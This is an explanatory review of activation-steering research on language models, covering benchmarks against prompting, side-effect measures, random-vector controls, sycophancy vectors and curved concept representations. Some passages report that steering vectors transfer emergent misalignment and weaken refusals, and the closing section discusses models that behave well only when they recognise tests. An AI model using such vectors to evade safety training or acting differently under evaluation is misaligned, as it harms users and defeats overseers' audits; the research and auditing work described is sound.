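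| Method | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| S-PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

A-PSR beat prompting on all three models, but by a point or less on the two Llama models. Varying the steering strength by token clearly helped at a single layer but made little difference with steering at every layer. Most of A-PSR's advantage over older methods therefore seems to come from training at all layers to copy the prompt's effect.

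In these tests, the training responses came from prompts that had already brought out the trait. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the "elicitation overhang" that Turner and colleagues proposed, in which steering can bring out abilities that no prompt can.

Prompting did better on instructions about format and language, such as answering without commas. The best steering method beat prompting on two of four models, but Gemma-2 9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with prompting and 71.9% with A-PSR. Some of the instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and one vector for "sections" cannot convey that number. With those instructions excluded, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

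### Eleven kinds of side effect

AxBench checks for only two kinds of damage, to relevance and to fluency. Yang and colleagues kept its models and its type of concept but measured eleven side effects. Besides relevance and fluency, these cover general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmless requests. They combine the eleven into one figure:

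$$E = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on measure $j$ and $s_j$ is the range of its scale, with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means the model's scores worsened by an average of a tenth of the scale's range.

No steering method, at any strength and on either model, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting while doing less damage. The researchers checked whether this depended on weighting the eleven measures equally. They tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both counts. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

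Some steering methods express the concept more strongly than prompting does, but with greater side effects. These are the English results for the 9B model on 50 concepts, shown as changes from the unsteered model. All scales run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
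| One fixed sentence as prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A-PSR has the highest overall AxBench score in this comparison. But its composite side effect on this model was 0.12, and the losses of relevance and fluency in the table are only 10% and 5% of their scales. If those losses are typical, the other nine measures in the composite must have fallen by about 13% on average, and most of the damage would be of kinds that AxBench doesn't measure.

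Unlike prompting, A-PSR also needs labelled examples. When Yang and colleagues gave each method 24 examples per concept instead of 144, prompting had a higher overall score than A-PSR on both models. Gradient-trained methods generally had better trade-offs than methods that only subtract or average activations, such as ActAdd and CAA.

For some methods, steering with small positive coefficients raised the 2B model's accuracy on general knowledge, which was unrelated to the steering target. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain didn't come from just disturbing the model slightly.

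Two other benchmarks cover additional tasks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces SteerEval, which arranges goals from broad to specific in areas such as personality and language style, and reports that control gets worse as goals become more specific. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether steering can set the language of the answer. It uses the same 70 questions in 32 languages and includes prompting for comparison.

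### Misbehaviour outside the intended area

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector can transfer the effect to a model that never had this fine-tuning.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations at each layer. They then added these vectors to the original model. The original model almost never gave harmful answers on two safety benchmarks, but with the vectors added it gave harmful and coherent answers in all 16 categories of request, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad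 medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports also had this effect. It appeared in other model families too, though its severity varied widely with the model's size and the layer. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers only up to a point, after which the text became incoherent.

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally a more severe risk than fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven, because their main experiments used a coefficient of 3, which adds three times the average shift that fine-tuning had caused. The vectors also came from models trained on harmful material, so the experiments don't show that a vector for weddings or politeness would do the same. But ordinary vectors can be unsafe too. The researchers cite earlier work in which CAA vectors made models easier to jailbreak and even random vectors weakened refusals.

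### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o-mini assigns the three main scores in both AxBench and Yang's benchmark. To check it for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered texts. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.57, so it is about as reliable as one more human rater, though the human raters didn't agree very closely. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training examples and the steering prompts, so methods could score higher by matching its criteria for expressing a concept. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek for the writing, and prompting and A-PSR still scored well above the simple vectors.

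AxBench tunes the steering strength, or coefficient, for every concept and scores it on separate requests. This is fair among steering methods but gives them a chance to adapt that the prompt doesn't get, which makes prompting's win in 2025 more convincing and A-PSR's lead of 0.045 on the 9B model less convincing. Other researchers tune more generously. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) takes the best answer across all coefficients for each question, whereas a real user has to choose the coefficient before seeing the answers. If each of five coefficients had an independent 20% chance of success, selecting answers this way would give a success rate of 67%.

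The harmonic mean gives a score of 1.5 both to a reply that expresses the concept fully but only half answers the request and to one that answers fully but only half expresses the concept. On the 2B model, A-PSR's higher score came from stronger expression of the concept, while relevance dropped noticeably. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests a stricter rule that requires both relevance and fluency to reach a minimum. Scores fell sharply once the minimum rose above 1.2 out of 2, and they fell most for the methods with the strongest steering effects. However, a strict minimum leaves only the concepts on which every method passes, so some methods appeared to improve because their worst concepts had dropped out.

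*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that its steering prompts, which GPT-4o-mini wrote following the AxBench procedure, average 93 tokens. They are much more realistic than the bare prompt "weddings" in the GPT-2-XL post. The procedure writes one prompt per concept and doesn't search for better ones, so better prompts might score higher. The prompts also tell the model to mention the concept even where it seems out of place. This suits the benchmark's task, but few users want unrelated concepts in their answers, and success at this task is little evidence of success with traits such as honesty.

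AxBench and Yang's benchmark use only Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which date from 2024. Prompting scored 47% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while LoRA scored slightly lower. Prompting's lead over simple steering vectors may grow as models get better at following instructions, but two sizes from one family aren't enough to establish a trend.

### What steering can still offer

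Steering has a coefficient that users can turn up or down, and the benchmarks measure its effect. In AxBench, relevance fell steadily for every method as the coefficient rose. Expression of the concept mostly kept rising at the later layers, but rose and then fell at the earlier ones. This limits the useful range. The benchmarks don't compare adjusting the coefficient with prompting for more or less of a concept. Wording can change the strength too, since Yang's two prompts produced concept gains of 1.08 and 1.45 on the 9B model.

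A steering vector takes up no room in the prompt, which would save roughly 93 tokens per request compared with AxBench's prompts. AxBench's score does not include this saving, and Yang does not measure running costs. A developer would have to weigh the saving against the work of training a vector, because vectors made without training, such as differences in means, scored far below prompting.

The best-measured advantage comes from using both methods together. In the tests on format and language instructions, adding S-PSR to the prompt raised accuracy on all four models:

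| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and S-PSR | Change in coherence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | −2.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | −6.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | −0.2 |

Rimsky and colleagues had found a similar result for CAA and system prompts on most behaviours. Here the gains are larger, and a program checks whether the model followed each instruction, so the results don't depend on grading by a model.

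The same vector can also detect a concept in a text. On AxBench's separate detection test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, difference in means scored 0.942 and asking a language model scored 0.929. A linear probe scored 0.940 on detection but only 0.098 on steering, much like the logistic-regression direction that Zou and colleagues had tested.

Resistance to attack is the least certain advantage of steering. A user's message can override a developer's prompt but can't remove a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte mention this advantage, but their three benchmarks don't include such attacks. Yang and colleagues count jailbreaks as a side effect of steering towards other concepts, which doesn't show whether a user's message can override the behaviour that the vector is meant to produce.

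## Does successful steering show that the model represents a concept as a direction?

The benchmarks evaluate steering as a way to control a model's output. Turner's team also saw it as evidence about how the model works. In the GPT-2-XL post, they argued that if adding "Love" minus "Hate" makes the text more loving across many prompts, and a larger coefficient makes it even more loving, then the model uses a linear feature for love, meaning that it represents love as a direction in activation space.

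The team considered successful steering stronger evidence than a probe could give. A probe may find information that the model never uses, or rely on something that tends to accompany loving text. Steering changes the output, so the later layers must respond to the vector in some way. But the team warned in a footnote that "there need not be a 'wedding' feature direction in GPT-2-XL". They had observed only that certain vectors reliably led to text that looked to them more like wedding text, which could happen in many ways.

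### Effect, specificity and use

The argument from steering to a linear feature combines three claims:

1. Adding the vector changes the model's behaviour in the intended way.
2. The change is specific to this vector, so other vectors that disturb the model equally would not produce it.
3. The model itself uses this direction when it processes ordinary text.

Testing a steering vector on new prompts can show that it has an effect, and comparing it with other vectors can show how specific that effect is, but neither shows what the model does without steering.

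A little calculus shows why a vector can work without matching anything in the model. Let $s$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of a loving word minus that of a hateful one. For a small coefficient $c$, adding the vector $v$ changes the score by

$$\Delta s \approx c\; v\cdot g$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Any vector with a positive dot product with $g$ raises the score, and that includes half of all possible directions. Luo and colleagues measured the gradient for one CAA vector, meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The cosine between the vector and the gradient was only 0.15. This is about eleven times what a random vector typically achieves, but about 98% of the CAA vector's squared length still lay in other directions.

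### Why a random vector is a weak control

The usual test of specificity is the random-vector control, which compares the steering vector's effect with that of random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. For the Qwen vector, the cosines with the random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.014. The control can therefore show that a steering vector works better than nearly unrelated vectors, but not that it works better than moderately similar ones.

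Luo and colleagues therefore compared the CAA vector with 960 others. They adjusted each vector's coefficient until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. Turner's team had matched random vectors to the steering vector by length, but vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A third of the vectors in Luo's comparison were random, and another third were random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations varied most.

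The remaining third were sign-randomised vectors, which the researchers built from the same contrast pairs as the CAA vector. For each pair $i$, they took the usual difference $d_i$ between the two activations, then flipped a coin to decide whether to keep it or reverse it:

$$v_{\text{random sign}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\, d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

The texts and the arithmetic stay the same, but the wanted answer no longer consistently counts as positive. If the CAA vector works because its labels are consistent, vectors made without consistent labels should do worse.

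The CAA vector raised the score for the wanted answer by 4.23. The table gives the 95th percentile of the comparison vectors' effects.

| Comparison vectors (320 of each) | Effect exceeded by 1 in 20 | Share of the CAA effect | Number that beat CAA | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 56% | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 91% | 0 | 8% |
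| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 97% | 4 | 25% |

The CAA vector clearly beat the random vectors but failed the preregistered comparison with the sign-randomised vectors. The corrected p-value was 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01.

#### The control can rebuild the original vector

That failure is less damaging than it sounds, because many of the sign-randomised vectors resembled the CAA vector. Suppose three pairs all have the same difference $d$. If randomisation reverses one of the differences, the average is $d/3$. The researchers then scale it up until it disturbs the model as much as the CAA vector does, which gives the CAA vector again. If two are reversed instead, the result is the CAA vector pointing the other way.

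Real pairs agree less closely, but the same thing happens to a degree. The four sign-randomised vectors that beat CAA had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93. Using more pairs does not solve the problem, since the leftover part of the CAA direction shrinks no faster than the rest of the average. How far the cosines spread out from zero depends mainly on

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

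where $u$ is the CAA vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. $A$ is 1 when all the differences lie along one line. For the Qwen vector it was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and data, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

The control is therefore least informative where the pairs agree most. Luo's group kept the preregistered verdict but recommended reporting $A$ and the cosines with any such comparison.

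#### How precisely does the effect pick out a direction?

The comparison vectors also show how quickly the effect fades as a vector turns away from the CAA direction. These are averages over all three kinds:

| Cosine with the CAA vector | Angle | Share of the CAA effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26° | 97% |
| 0.69 | 46° | 91% |
| 0.49 | 61° | 85% |
| 0.30 | 73° | 73% |
| 0.12 | 83° | 54% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 29% |

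A vector 61 degrees away from the CAA vector still had 85% of its effect, so a large steering effect is poor evidence that a vector is the one direction that matters. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. The three kinds of vector also differ in ways other than their angle to the CAA vector.

The bottom row is surprising, because if only direction mattered, vectors perpendicular to the CAA vector should have no effect on average. A forum reader suggested under Rimsky's first sycophancy post that almost any disturbance might push a model away from a popular falsehood, and something similar may be happening here. But disturbance can't be the main explanation, because reversing the CAA vector lowered the score by 3.90, almost as much as adding it raised the score.

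A vector can also pass all these comparisons. Luo and colleagues ran a separate test in which the coin flips always kept half the differences and reversed the other half in every block of 16 pairs. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a detoxification vector passed only in DeepSeek. None of the three passes held up when the researchers allowed for a small violation of the test's assumptions.

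### Less sycophantic, or more disagreeable?

Even a highly specific vector may have the wrong name. Luo's group tested whether their anti-sycophancy vectors made models more truthful by writing two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A truthful model should correct the first user and agree with the second.

In tests of Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods each, the steering vectors raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four cases, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, they also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. These vectors seem to make the model oppose the user whether or not the user is right. One possible reason is that, in the data used to build the vectors, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with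 "Yes".

Three people also rated written answers from both models. With the vector, DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen hardly changed. The same vector can therefore look like truthfulness on one test and contrariness on another, so its effect on a single score doesn't show which concept, if either, it represents.

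### When contrast pairs agree

CAA assumes that one vector can stand in for hundreds of separate differences. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this assumption in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the behaviours that Tan's group studied. For each behaviour, Braun measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference.

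A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why agreement should matter. Every difference below has length 5.

| | Differences | Average | Length of average | Cosine of each difference with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agree | (4, 3), (5, 0), (4, −3) | (4.33, 0) | 4.33 | 0.80, 1.00, 0.80 |
| Pairs that disagree | (4, 3), (0, −5), (−3, 4) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.75 | 0.89, −0.89, 0.45 |

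In the top row, adding the average difference moves the activation for all three questions roughly from the unwanted answer towards the wanted one. In the bottom row, the differences mostly cancel, so their average is short, and it points almost directly opposite to the direction that would move the second question's activation towards the wanted answer.

Across the 36 behaviours, Braun found that steering effects tended to be larger and more reliable when the differences agreed more closely in direction. The relative variation in their lengths was about the same for behaviours that were easy to steer and those that were hard, so disagreement in direction is the more likely problem.

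The pairs were not closely aligned even for the behaviours that were easiest to steer. For those behaviours, a typical difference vector was about twice as long as the average of all the difference vectors, and for the hardest behaviours it was more than four times as long. If all the difference vectors had the same length, their mean cosine with the average vector would be the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest. Some of the mismatch probably comes from harmless details of individual questions.

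For behaviours that were hard to steer, the activations for wanted and unwanted answers also overlapped along the steering direction. A trained classifier could find other directions that separated them, but Braun scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he had used to train them. In 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can separate 1,000 points under almost any labelling, so this result does not show that the model represents those behaviours along another direction.

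#### Different vectors for the same behaviour

The thesis also compares seven ways of writing the prompts for each behaviour, for example with an instruction, worked examples or the answer letter filled in. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular. The vectors still worked about equally well on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others.

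This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each vector isolates the model's single direction for the behaviour. Braun interprets the vectors as different straight-line approximations of something that isn't straight. They could also influence the answer through different mechanisms.

Agreement between prompt pairs helps to predict which behaviours will respond to CAA, but increasing it artificially does not make steering reliable. In some versions, Braun put an instruction encouraging the behaviour before the positive prompts and one discouraging it before the negative prompts. The pairs then agreed much more closely, but across the seven kinds of prompt, steering still moved between 29% and 43% of test answers the wrong way. The contrast between the two instructions probably adds much the same component to every pair's difference in activations, whether or not that component helps to steer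 the model. Both results come from one model and multiple-choice questions, and low agreement might reflect poor questions as well as a curved representation.

### Concepts on a curve

The evidence for curved representations is clearer for concepts with a known order. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", its activations for the seven possible answers form a rough circle, with neighbouring days next to each other. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Goodfire, used this circle to compare steering along a straight line with steering along a curve.

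They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the model's activation at layer 28 with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the probabilities of the answers. The straight path between the averages $h_0$ and $h_1$ is

$$\pi(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

which amounts to adding a growing fraction of the vector $h_1 - h_0$. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre. No day's activations lie there, so it is unclear what the model should do with such a point.

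Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and Goodfire describes stretches where the most likely words weren't days. Wurgaft and colleagues found similar contrasts for months, letters and ages. They also reversed the experiment by searching for activations that would make the output probabilities change in the natural order, and found a curve of much the same shape.

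Before any steering, the researchers had compared distances between activations with distances between the corresponding output probabilities, which they measured along the curve of natural outputs:

| Task | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
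| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Together, these results are better evidence about the model's own computations than a successful vector addition, because they connect the activations to the probabilities the model produces without steering. One would expect normal outputs where the curve passes through averages of real activations, so the points between those averages are the more informative test.

The results don't discredit the love vector. Both paths end at the same activation, so a developer who only wants the answer "Thursday" could take either one. The curve helps at intermediate strengths, but researchers can draw it only if they know how a concept's values are arranged, and honesty has no known set of values comparable to the seven weekdays. A flat circle also takes only two directions to describe, which is more than one but still a simple linear structure.

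#### When one fixed vector is not enough

In the weekday example, a single vector also cannot move the model to Friday from both Monday and Saturday, because the first move requires $h_{\text{Fri}} - h_{\text{Mon}}$ and the second requires $h_{\text{Fri}} - h_{\text{Sat}}$. A more flexible method could first remove whatever the activation contains about the current day and then add Friday.

In the workshop paper *Steering Clear*, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) compared fixed vectors with more flexible methods of this kind, which use projections, on a toy classification task. They made the task harder by varying how many features the network had to pack into its activations, how many attributes they steered at once, and how many values each attribute could take. Fixed vectors did worse as the task became harder in any of these ways, while the flexible methods got worse only when they had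 too little data.

With little data, however, fixed vectors usually won regardless of the task's difficulty. A fixed vector has few parameters to estimate, so it can be the best choice even when it describes the network poorly. This is another reason not to infer a linear feature from successful steering on a small dataset. Krasheninnikov and Krueger did not test language models, and their toy network did not cover continuous features or features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

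### Useful without being faithful

Someone who only wants to control a model can reasonably argue that this question doesn't matter much. A developer who wants more cheerful answers can measure cheerfulness and side effects directly. If the vector works on new prompts without much damage, the developer doesn't need to know whether it matches how the model represents cheerfulness. Braun makes a similar point about the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent features as directions. A perfect feature direction would work in every context, change its feature smoothly and leave all other features unchanged, but he writes that "partial satisfaction is often enough for steering".

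Successful steering supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that some features are approximately linear. The circular representation of weekdays counts against the strong version, which is that nearly all features are. So do small recurrent networks in which the same direction represents different things at different distances from the origin.

Finding out whether a model uses a direction requires experiments on ordinary runs. If $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, researchers can remove the part of each activation that lies along it:

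$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

If the model normally relies on that direction to write loving text, this should make such text rarer and leave most other text unchanged. Success would not prove that the direction represents only love, since other features may share it. But the experiment would test how the model uses its own activations, rather than how it reacts to the unfamiliar ones produced by adding a large vector.

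### Steering as evidence in a safety audit

The difference between controlling a model's behaviour and describing how the model works matters most when someone uses steering to draw conclusions about safety. Suppose a developer suspects that a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them as tests. The developer makes a vector from prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, subtracts it from the model's activations, and finds that harmful answers rise from 2% to 6%. This rise does not by itself establish that the model had been giving fewer harmful answers because it recognised the tests.

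The same rise could occur if any disturbance weakens the model's safety training, and earlier researchers found that even random vectors can make models refuse less. If random vectors that disturb the model equally also raise the rate to 5%, the result provides little evidence about test recognition. If the rate stays at 2%, the developer still has to rule out other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as length or formality. Prompts that look like real use but are as formal as the tests would help, just as the correct-user prompts did for sycophancy.

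Luo and colleagues propose that auditors fix the strength of the disturbance in advance, choose every coefficient without looking at the behaviour of interest, and report how similar the comparison vectors are to the real one. They also recommend testing the reversed vector and reporting results separately for each model. These details would help readers of a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, judge which conclusions a steering experiment supports.

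Subtracting a poor vector might change nothing even if the model does recognise tests, so a negative result needs its own check. Luo's group built artificial vectors with known cosines to the gradient and tested which ones their comparisons could detect. Under a rule that required beating 95% of the comparison vectors of every kind, they detected an artificial vector only at a cosine of 0.20. The rule missed artificial vectors at 0.15, the cosine of the real CAA vector, which had a large effect. An audit with similarly low sensitivity could report that steering revealed no hidden behaviour when the method had little chance of finding it.
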